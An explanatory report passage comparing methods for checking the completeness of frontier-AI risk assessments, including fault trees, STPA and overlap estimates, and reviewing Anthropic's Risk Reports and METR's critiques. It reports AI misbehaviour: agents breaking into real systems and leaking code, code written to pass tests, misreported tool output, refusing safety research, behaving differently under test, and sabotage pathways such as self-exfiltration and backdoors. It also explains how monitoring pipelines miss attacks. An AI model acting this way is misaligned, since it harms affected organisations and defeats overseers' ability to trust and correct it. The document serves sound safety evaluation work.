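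Lewis and colleagues wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing these trees. In their view, analysts need to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They weren't convinced that WASH-1400 had done this for fires, earthquakes or accidents started by people, all of which it had treated as negligible.

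The regulator later called this problem "completeness uncertainty". It covers both risks that analysts know they have left out and risks they don't know about. Analysts can record and explain a known omission, and often estimate how large it could be. They can't do this for unknown risks, so protection against those has to come from a safety margin or from a safeguard that works whatever the cause. At the software company, the engineer who can stop the agent is such a safeguard.

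A known omission can also be hard to see if it takes the form of an assumption. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a critic of the nuclear industry, lists several such assumptions from reactor risk studies. Analysts assumed that reactor pressure vessels never fail and that ageing does no damage, although ageing materials had killed four workers. They also assumed that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating records show. Each assumption removes a branch from the tree, just as "no internet access" removed one from Anthropic's tests.

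The other lesson that carries over well is that safeguards can fail together from a shared cause. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in ten. Both fail one time in 100 if their failures are independent, but at least one time in 20 if half of each safeguard's failures come from the same fault. OpenAI's sandboxes had this weakness because they all shared one package store. A company that runs its agent and its monitor on the same model could have it too, since both may share a blind spot.

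In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. But WASH-1400 had correctly identified small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as major contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's priorities didn't adequately reflect this. All three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

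The study was therefore more useful for showing how accidents happen than for estimating their probabilities. The review group recommended using trees in this way where data are lacking, and stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify". Frontier developers could follow the same advice. The software company's fault tree would show that a leak can start with an honest mistake even if nobody had estimated the probability.

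### The four steps of STPA

STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas (2018), raise a more basic objection to trees in their handbook. They argue that many accidents happen even though no part has failed. The Mars Polar Lander's sensors sent false signals when its legs unfolded, which was expected behaviour, but its software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The Nimrod's fuel valve and hot duct also worked as designed. Analysts who look for broken parts can easily miss such accidents.

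STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Its four steps appear below with the handbook's example of an aircraft's automatic brakes.

| Step | What the analysts work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | What nobody is willing to lose, and which states of the system would lead to that in the worst conditions | People die. The aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground |
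| Control structure | Who or what gives instructions, to whom, and what information comes back | The crew sets the brake controller, which operates the brakes and receives data such as wheel speed |
| Unsafe control actions | When an instruction, or the lack of one, would lead to a hazard | The controller doesn't brake after landing |
| Loss scenarios | Why that would happen, or why a correct instruction might have no effect | The wheels slide on a wet runway, so the data suggest that the aircraft is still in the air |

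In the third step, analysts consider four ways each instruction could go wrong: somebody could fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas call this list "provably complete".

They also tell analysts to link every unsafe action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, which provides the traceability that most AI frameworks lack. If an action identified in the third step is clearly dangerous but doesn't match any hazard listed in the first, the list is probably missing a hazard.

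The method deliberately leaves out likelihood. Analysts record an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may not work. On the Nimrod, this rule would have kept a dry-bay fire under discussion even though the bay supposedly had a suppression system. Leveson and Thomas also give a reason to distrust failure rates. A manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

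### An agent at an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an agent much like the software company's. The agent works inside an AI developer, runs research experiments, reads and writes code, and uses the web. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, so other models and people check its work. Mylius took this setup from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues, which addresses the risk that the agent leaks the company's secret code.

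He listed six losses and 18 hazards and drew a diagram of who instructs and checks whom. He numbered at least 24 control actions, so asking about the four possibilities for each means at least 96 questions. These are the answers to the four questions about the instruction to shut the agent down.

| Possibility | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Code is leaving and the team doesn't shut the agent down |
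| Given when it does harm | The team shuts it down although nothing has leaked |
| Wrong time | The team waits too long after an attempted leak |
| Wrong duration | The team keeps it shut down long after dealing with the problem |

Mylius links the late shutdown to 12 of his 18 hazards, which is a reason to address it early, even without an estimate of its probability. An inventory of capabilities would not include it, because a slow response is a property of the company, not the model.

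In STPA's fourth step, analysts ask what information the person with the stop button needs and why it might not arrive. OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue after the June alert suggests that this question is worth asking. The right answer is easier to give in hindsight, but STPA requires analysts to look for one beforehand.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. He recommends using it to complement capability thresholds and model tests, or to check their coverage. His caution is justified because a demonstration by one analyst doesn't show what a good team would have found without the method.

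He also notes that the demonstration follows only one loss and one hazard in detail, leaves out the work done before deployment, and omits safeguards that a real company would add. He picked four unsafe actions to show a range of scenarios and doesn't claim that they matter most.

Mylius also assumes that his 18 hazards come from a threat model somebody has already produced, and this assumption matters more for completeness. STPA helped him find how those hazards could arise, but it did little to test whether the list was right. All six losses in his analysis fall on the AI company, such as lost secrets, fines and damage to its reputation, so an attack on an outside organisation would come up only through a resulting lawsuit or bad press. He notes that a full analysis might include other people's losses, and the attack on Hugging Face shows why it should.

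### Loss of control in a feedback loop

In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. In STAMP, the theory behind STPA, it means more broadly that whoever or whatever should have kept a system within safe limits didn't do so, which is how STAMP explains accidents. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, use the broader meaning to organise the many concerns that AI researchers group under the term.

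Barrett and colleagues start from a simple feedback loop. A controller gives instructions, an actuator carries them out, a process responds, and a sensor reports back. For each part, they provide prompts about how AI could cause trouble. For example, the controller might have an inaccurate picture of the process, or the sensor's report might arrive too late. An AI system can be either the controller or the process under control. They stress that an AI system may behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

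Prompts like these could help a team that knows its product well but has little experience with AI failures. The paper demonstrates them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

The framework covers one simple kind of loop while a system is in operation. Barrett and colleagues haven't yet extended it to groups of agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems with no single controller. They don't try to address alignment, and they leave open whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than today's. Much of the concern about losing control of AI involves these excluded cases, including groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The paper is still useful for ordinary products, where one agent does one job and a person is supposed to be watching.

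### The two methods on the same agent

On the software company's agent, the methods would lead assessors to different hazards first.

| | Probabilistic risk assessment | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | What the agent can do, knows and has access to, and what could suffer harm | What the company can't accept losing, and who controls the agent |
| Finds early | A planted document makes the agent leak code. The agent uses passwords it finds in old files | The engineer stops the agent too late. The filter's warnings go to somebody who can't stop it |
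| May find late | Unclear authority and missing information among the staff | Harm that spreads beyond the company. New skills after a model update |
| Produces | Scenarios with levels of likelihood and severity | Constraints, such as how quickly the engineer must be able to stop the agent |
| Depends on the analyst for | Which scenarios to develop, and almost every estimate | The list of losses, the boundary of the system and the contexts considered |

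A good team could find all of these hazards with either method. A fault tree can include a slow engineer, and an STPA diagram can include customers. But the order in which the team finds them matters if it has two weeks before a launch and stops when time runs out.

The agent might accidentally write a security flaw into code that hospitals install. Wisakanto and colleagues list ways harm spreads through society, so their assessors would probably trace the flaw to the hospitals. In STPA, the flaw would come up early only if someone had listed harm to customers as a loss. However, assessors who work through a taxonomy of AI capabilities have no particular reason to ask whether the on-call engineer is allowed to stop the agent at night.

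There is little evidence on how much effort these methods take. Wisakanto and colleagues say that their method takes substantial resources, and that the thorough versions may be too slow for urgent decisions or too expensive for small organisations. For STPA, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects in a service and concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned service reliability, so it is only a rough guide to the effort STPA would take for frontier AI.

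The software company's agent is much simpler. There are five main control actions: an engineer assigns a task, an engineer stops the agent, the agent changes the code, the agent sends something out, and the filter blocks it. That makes 20 questions for the third step, which a small team could probably answer in a few days. The loss scenarios would take longer. A PRA of the same agent would also need an estimate for each step of each scenario, and evidence to support it.

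### Invented numbers and missing boxes

Critics can say that PRA's probabilities are invented. If each of the four figures in the leak example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 31. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for unprecedented events will be imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them, so they use broad bands. They also argue that critics can correct a guess if it is documented.

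That is a fair answer if readers see the reasoning along with the number. WASH-1400's executive summary suggests that they often won't. It was the most widely read part of the study, and it didn't adequately convey the uncertainty. A report card with a single risk level could easily have the same problem, although Wisakanto and colleagues say that readers should always consult it together with the scenarios and reasons.

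Leveson and Thomas go further and argue that probabilities don't suit software or people, because neither fails at random. This objection is stronger when someone deliberately attacks the system. If the filter lets one attempt in five through, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this by telling assessors to count opportunities as well as the chance of success at each. But an attacker who learns from each failure improves the odds further, which a fixed success rate doesn't capture.

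Because STPA leaves out probabilities, analysts can rank its results by the seriousness of the losses but can't say whether a risk is small enough to accept. The EU Code requires an estimate of both probability and severity, so a developer couldn't meet this requirement with STPA alone. A developer with 200 unsafe control actions and no idea which are likely would be in a similar position to the infrastructure agencies, which had lists of uses and safeguards without likelihoods.

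Assessors also need to decide when either analysis is finished. Wisakanto and colleagues require them to record why they have looked at enough scenarios for each aspect before moving on, so a reviewer can at least disagree with their reasons. In STPA, analysts limit the work by drawing a boundary around what the designers can influence, but the boundary may leave out something important. Mylius, for instance, put the internet outside his system, although his hazards do include data leaving the company for the internet.

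The claim that STPA's list of four possibilities is "provably complete" applies only to instructions already in the diagram, so analysts won't ask the four questions about a connection that nobody drew. In OpenAI's case, a diagram of the intended design would have shown agents fetching software from a package store, but not using the store to send each other messages, because nobody had designed it for that. An analyst might still have found the problem in the fourth step by asking what else could influence an agent, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

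Neither method has been thoroughly tested on frontier AI. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the PRA workbook, it was an early version in initial user testing. Experts who reviewed the method liked how it breaks down scenarios, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and most of those comparisons probably involved systems that engineers understand much better than a language model.

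A developer can combine the two methods by using STPA to find how people and safeguards might fail, adding those failures to a fault tree, and estimating likelihoods only where it has some evidence. The software company could add a slow response by the engineer to the fault tree for leaked code, then time a few unannounced drills to see how often slow responses occur.

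## How to test whether an assessment is adequate

An unannounced drill tests a single estimate in a fault tree. A reader who wants to rely on the whole assessment also needs to know whether the other entries are sound and how much is missing. Six tests can reveal errors and omissions but can't prove that there are none. They have little track record on frontier AI, so most of the evidence for them comes from other fields or single cases.

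### Tracing a sample in both directions

In a disposition audit, someone outside the team that wrote the assessment picks entries at random and traces their links. To trace forward, the auditor starts with an inventory item, such as persuasive writing on the API, and looks for a linked hazard or a reason for excluding the item. To trace backward, the auditor starts with a hazard and looks for its sources, the evidence behind its likelihood, and its safeguard. An entry fails if a link is missing or wrong. The auditor should report the failure rate for each direction separately, because a developer can link every capability to a hazard and still rely on safeguards that nobody has checked.

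Small samples give only rough estimates of the failure rate. If an auditor draws 50 of the 275 cells in the first section's larger table and six fail, the sample's failure rate is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. If none of 30 sampled entries fails, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

A small random sample is enough to detect a widespread problem. At least 40% of the entries in the Nimrod's hazard log were open when BAE Systems handed the log over. An auditor who read ten entries at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one open entry (1 − 0.6¹⁰).

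Backward tracing is good at finding gaps like one at Anthropic. The company ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor could have found this without knowing any biology by starting from the filter and asking for proof that it was running on every surface.

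The result depends on how far the auditor follows the last link. An auditor would have passed the entry in the Nimrod's file that said "detection and suppression system" unless they had looked inside the aircraft. Developers can automate some of these checks. Anthropic, for example, tests that two machines can't exchange network traffic when they shouldn't be able to.

GAO's review of the 17 infrastructure assessments is the closest thing to evidence for this test. Like GAO's checklist, a disposition audit can't detect a hazard that is missing from both the inventory and the list of hazards.

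### Two teams and the overlap between them

A second team can help estimate how many hazards an assessment has missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have borrowed the method for inspections, in which several people separately read a design or a piece of code and list its defects. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects everyone missed, which helps a manager decide whether to inspect again.

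Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, and 20 hazards appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 30 imply a total of about 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 of the estimated 60 are missing. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. With lists of this size, the true total could plausibly be as high as 70, so as many as 20 might be missing.

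The calculation assumes the teams work independently. Suppose both start from the same published taxonomy, and the overlap rises to 27. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 27, or about 44. The teams have found 43 hazards between them, so it looks as if only one is missing. If the true total is still 60, they have missed 17. The taxonomy made the teams agree more without making either list more complete. Two teams that ask the same chatbot for ideas could have the same problem.

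Keeping the teams apart doesn't fully solve this, because some hazards are much easier to think of than others. Suppose 30 of the 60 hazards are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of listing any one of them. The other 30 are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, each team lists 30 hazards, and about 25 appear on both lists. The estimated total is then about 37 instead of 60.

These errors all make the estimate too low, so a developer should take a large estimated gap seriously but treat a small one as weak reassurance. Giving the teams different methods, such as a PRA taxonomy for one and an STPA control diagram for the other, can reduce the problem. If the methods lead them to different hazards, their findings will overlap less and the estimate may be too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low.

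Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. If both lists contain "cyberattack", a careless matcher will count an overlap even though one team meant attacks on hospitals and the other meant attacks on banks. A third person should do the matching under rules written beforehand. Even then, the estimate is only a count, so the ten missing hazards could all be trivial or could include the worst one.

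### Incidents, planted gaps and open-ended testing

Reviewers can use real incidents to test an assessment without relying on anyone's imagination. In a back-test, they take the assessment as it stood before an incident and look for the scenario that occurred. If it isn't there, they work out whether the assessors missed the surface, the propensity, the hazard or a weakness in the safeguard. MIRI describes a similar practice in the petroleum industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn "unknown" risks into "known" ones, which management must either formally accept or plan to reduce.

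Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) compares problems that appeared after the release of earlier models with those the company had found in testing. Anthropic says they generally match, and gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which wrote code to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem. The closest thing to an exception was Claude Opus 4.5's occasional refusal to help with AI safety research, which Anthropic's staff missed but the UK AI Security Institute found before release. This is useful evidence about the pre-release testing, though Anthropic gives no count, and the comparison omits any problem that nobody noticed after release.

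The break-ins that began in April, during Anthropic's hacking tests, are a harder back-test of the same report. The report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and none involves Claude attacking a real company that it takes for a fictional one. Anthropic could fairly reply that the report covers only catastrophic risks, which these break-ins were not. But the report also relies on Anthropic noticing when something goes badly wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) doubts that it would, because the company found the break-ins so late.

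Reviewers who already know about an incident can easily convince themselves that a vague entry covered it, so they should write down what would count as a match before opening the assessment. Incidents also provide little evidence about the catastrophes that frameworks focus on, because none of those catastrophes has happened.

A developer can estimate how many hazards a draft assessment omits by deleting some well-supported ones and counting how many its reviewers restore. Suppose it deletes ten, and the reviewers restore seven and also find 14 real omissions. If real omissions are as easy to spot as the deletions, the draft had 14 / 0.7 = 20 real omissions, and six remain. If they are half as easy to spot, it had 14 / 0.35 = 40, and 26 remain. The second assumption may be closer to the truth, because whoever chose the deletions already knew about those hazards.

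Developers already use planting to test safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has an AI supervisor that reads a sample of what its internal coding agents do. The company tested this supervisor on examples of sabotage in a pilot evaluation.

| Planted examples | Share the supervisor caught |
|---|---|
| Synthetic subtle attacks | 91% of 187 |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | All 37 |
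| Attacks from other outside researchers | 98% of 46 |
| Real transcripts edited by hand | All 5 |

The real transcripts are the most realistic, but there are only five of them. A supervisor that missed 45% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in 20. Anthropic also evaluated only the first stage of review. The supervisor raises about 10,000 alerts a week, and a second model, which the evaluation left out, removes common false alarms before a person reviews summaries and about 20 full transcripts. An attack that the supervisor flagged could therefore still never reach a human reader.

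In open-ended testing, testers get the model and its tools and look for anything surprising, without working from a list. The useful measure is how many of their findings are missing from the assessment. For example, SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent had presented a substitute script's output as the real tool's, which would have counted. This method can reveal behaviour that neither of two teams would have thought to list.

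Testing is poor at finding rare behaviour. Claude broke into real systems in about one in 23,500 test runs. At that rate, testers would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model may also behave better if it detects a test. Finding no problems therefore means little unless the developer reports how long the testers worked, what tools they had, and whether they saw signs that the model had detected the test.

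### Whether the test resembles the use

An accurate test can still be irrelevant to the scenario it is meant to support. A reviewer can check for this by listing the test's conditions next to the scenario's and noting each difference. The important conditions include the length of the interaction, the tools and time available, the safeguards in place, and whether the user adapts to the model's answers.

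In a paper on conversation length published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard. In one example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and the user's intention becomes clear only over the whole conversation.

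Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of the individual questions in such a scam. It would pass 98% of a test that asks each question separately. But in a conversation of 20 questions, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰) if the answers are independent. A scammer who learns from each refusal would probably have a higher chance of getting one.

Anthropic's method counts a conversation as a failure if the model responds inappropriately at any point. A second AI model plays the user and reacts to the answers, so the conversation can go differently each time. The company also recommends testing for unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal rate but doesn't help a person who needs sympathy and directions to human help.

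The simulated user may still be less persistent or inventive than a real criminal. The scoring can also be wrong. Developers often use another AI model as the judge, and Anthropic warns that a judge may pass an answer containing harmful information because the answer also contains a warning. In a separate Anthropic benchmark from August, a model that judged AI safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time. A developer would need to compare a sample of the judge's decisions with those of human experts before relying on the judge.

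Some mismatches between a test and real use make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent for data theft without the product's filters, which probably overstated the risk. The reviewer should therefore record whether each mismatch is likely to overstate or understate the risk. The best evidence that a test matches real use would come later, from comparing its results with misuse of the live product.

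### How Anthropic's Risk Reports list threats

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good subject for outside review because the company publishes much of its reasoning and has let METR criticise it publicly. The reports come out every three to six months under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and cover all of its models, including those used only internally. The February report addressed four threat models: sabotage by AI, automated research and development, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and novel types of these weapons.

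Anthropic says it chose which threats to focus on by looking for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI, and scenarios that are plausible when compared with history. It also considered whether a threat would give little warning and whether work on it would help with others. The company argues that concentrating on a few threats produces better safeguards than spreading its staff across many.

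It describes eight sabotage pathways and rates the obstacles to each. The two main obstacles are Claude Opus 4.6's apparent lack of any propensity for sabotage and the monitoring that might catch it.

| Pathway | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Doing quietly poor work on safety research | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few well-chosen safety projects | Moderate | Moderate |
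| Leaving backdoors in code for later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to an outside server and operating there | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

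Anthropic argues in the report that the eight pathways on this list, together with others that involve similar risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". It doesn't claim that the list is sufficient, and it says the space of such risks isn't deeply understood.

This is a sensible way to argue for completeness, because a safeguard can work against a pathway nobody has listed. But the argument depends heavily on the model's lack of propensity, which the table counts as a moderate or strong factor in all eight rows. In the three rows where monitoring is weak, the argument relies mostly on it. If Anthropic's tests of the model's goals were wrong, all eight pathways would be more dangerous than assessed, and so would any unlisted pathways the argument is supposed to cover.

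The August report used the same eight pathways but made a stronger claim, that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz rejects this, arguing that how a company handled the eight listed threats is evidence about unlisted ones only if it designed its safeguards without those eight in mind. Otherwise, the eight aren't representative of the threats it didn't anticipate.

His objection suggests a test in which outsiders write new pathways after Anthropic has finalized its safeguards, then check how many the safeguards would stop. Stopping eight out of eight would be encouraging but, as with ChatGPT agent's eight manual tests, wouldn't rule out a fairly high failure rate.

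The scope also seems to have narrowed between the two reports. Anthropic's February report included harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but according to Mowshowitz, the August report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He thinks this is the wrong lesson to draw from the attack on Hugging Face, where much of the harm was incidental to the agents' goals. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't among the report's main threat models, although he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own.

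### What METR disputed and what it couldn't see

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting several times, starting with a pilot report on sabotage in 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to drafts with and without redactions. An internal Anthropic team also reviewed the pilot report. Anthropic says both reviewers agreed with its assessment of the risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and that the exercise led it to revise its threat models substantially. This is fairly direct evidence that review can improve a list of threats.

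METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the 11 February report on Claude Opus 4.6, was also mostly favourable. It finds that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research in any important field, so the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate.

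| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's objection |
|---|---|
| AI research is an early indicator for other fields | Probably true, but the report needs to argue that dangerous automation in areas such as biology or cybersecurity won't come first |
| The model can't fully automate AI research, so the risk is low | AI could carry out all the research while people only set its direction, and progress could still speed up dramatically |
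| In a survey of 16 staff, nobody thought the model met the threshold | The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so the true risk could be anywhere from 0% to 50% |
| Five of the 16 first gave other answers, and Anthropic followed up with them | Following up only with people who saw more risk can push answers down, and one of the five never answered the question directly |

The first two objections concern completeness. METR found that the argument omitted a route to rapid progress and generalized from one field to all the others without justification. Checking whether Anthropic had described its survey accurately would not have revealed either problem.

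METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but some of it didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. A reviewer can therefore agree with a developer's conclusion and still find that the developer had not done enough to justify it.

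METR also had limited access and a limited remit. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. It didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report, and it didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. It lacked the expertise to examine closely whether AI research is an early indicator for those fields.

Anthropic could veto publication of the review. It made no redactions, but the veto matters because readers can't judge reviews that never appear. Anthropic partly compensated by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it had never appeared. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions. METR's study of rogue deployments at four developers includes a statement on whether redacted information was important to its conclusions,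 and other reviewers could easily copy this practice.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of the Risk Reports. The Next Web reports that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report. That report includes a review by Claude, which could help find errors but is hardly independent, since Claude is the subject.

### Conditions that would overturn the conclusion

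The sixth test is whether the developer says what would prove its assessment wrong. Under the EU Code, a Model Report should include such conditions. Anthropic's February report gives unusually detailed conditions for sabotage, with examples of findings that would undermine each of 13 important claims. Five of them follow.

| Claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Anthropic uses a model where a pathway clearly applies, and fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour |
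| The safeguards around the model still work | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage |
| People take part in critical safety work | A model does nearly all the work in a critical area, and no expert routinely reviews it in depth |
| Progress is gradual | A new model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the previous one, measured in episodes |
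| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence that a government using Claude relies on any AI language model in this way |

A reviewer should check that every claim the conclusion depends on has at least one condition, that somebody can observe that condition, and that a named person is watching for it. The conditions in the first two rows are easier to observe because they contain numbers. The condition in the last row is harder to observe, since Anthropic has limited visibility into how governments use its models and "credible evidence" may never reach the company.

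The conditions became relevant within months, when Claude Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz describes the jump in capability as equal to several ordinary releases. METR notes that the February report's claims about automated research don't apply to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wrote a separate risk update for it. If the February report hadn't stated its scope, Anthropic could have let readers assume that the risk was still "very low".

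Conditions also last only as long as the developer is willing to keep them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons between the two reports. The old threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says Anthropic's models may give relevant actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but someone who reads only the latest report would not know that the same finding might have met the old threshold. A reviewer should therefore compare each condition with its previous wording.

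A condition can also fail because the developer loses the means to check it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report on an internal model, in which Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but an even better condition would specify in advance what it will do once a test stops working.

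None of the 13 claims in the February report concerns the isolation of test environments, which is what failed in April. Stated conditions work only for assumptions the developer knows it has made. The developer has to rely on the other tests for the rest.

### Safety cases and the claim to be complete

Safety cases combine these pieces in one argument, and researchers disagree about whether those proposed for frontier AI are strong enough to rely on. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue in their March 2026 paper that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the method. In older industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project until the system is retired. Many AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, when the developer tries to show that a finished model doesn't do anything terrible.

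They compare this with aircraft, where an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds at it is only one step in showing that it is safe. If a developer waits until the end of development to assess risk, it can no longer change the training data or choose a design whose reasoning people can read. It has also missed its best chance to notice hazards that arise earlier, such as those in OpenAI's training runs.

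Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a document that confirms what its writers already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism they discuss, thinks that asking for safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence throughout development. That answers his point about evidence, but not the risk that staff who must argue for safety will look mainly for support. METR found that the framing of the automated research survey could have encouraged reassuring answers, which suggests that this risk is real.

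One possible remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that the MOD considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Still, someone whose job is to argue that the system is dangerous has a reason to look for missing hazards, while the writers of a safety case may not.

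Their own worked example shows how easily a safety case can omit completeness. Its top-level claim is that a frontier system won't lead to a catastrophe. The next level covers two hazardous events, a model that deceives its developers about its goals and one that helps with CBRN weapons, each with controls before and after deployment. They present these two as examples, not a full list, but even a perfect argument about both would leave the top-level claim unsupported, because the diagram includes no argument that there are no other hazardous events. A real safety case needs a separate branch for that argument, and the results of the first three tests would be natural evidence for it.

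MIRI's paper on unreasonable confidence, which gives its three writers' own views, is mainly about that missing branch. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that no unevaluated threat model carried substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive AI, saying that people didn't yet understand it well enough. The writers treat this omission as a counterexample. They think a company could justify leaving out persuasion by arguing that the chance of catastrophe is below some stated figure, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk. They want developers to publish estimates for every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of, and to add them up.

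This point is strong for known exclusions but harder to apply to unknown ones, where a precise figure would invite the misplaced trust that followed WASH-1400. The nuclear reviewers' standard of reasonable assurance is more realistic because it accepts that completeness can be argued for but never proved. But "reasonable" can also hide many assumptions, and MIRI's writers are right that an explicit guess is easier to criticise than an unstated assumption that the unlisted risk is zero.

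A developer can use the overlap estimate as a starting point for setting a margin for missed hazards. Suppose two teams have found 50 of an estimated 60 hazards. If the missing ten are on average as dangerous as the rest, the total risk is 20% higher than the assessed risk. If they are ten times as dangerous, perhaps because nobody has built safeguards against them, the total is three times the assessed risk. The developer can't tell from the lists which figure is closer, so it has to choose a margin and justify it.
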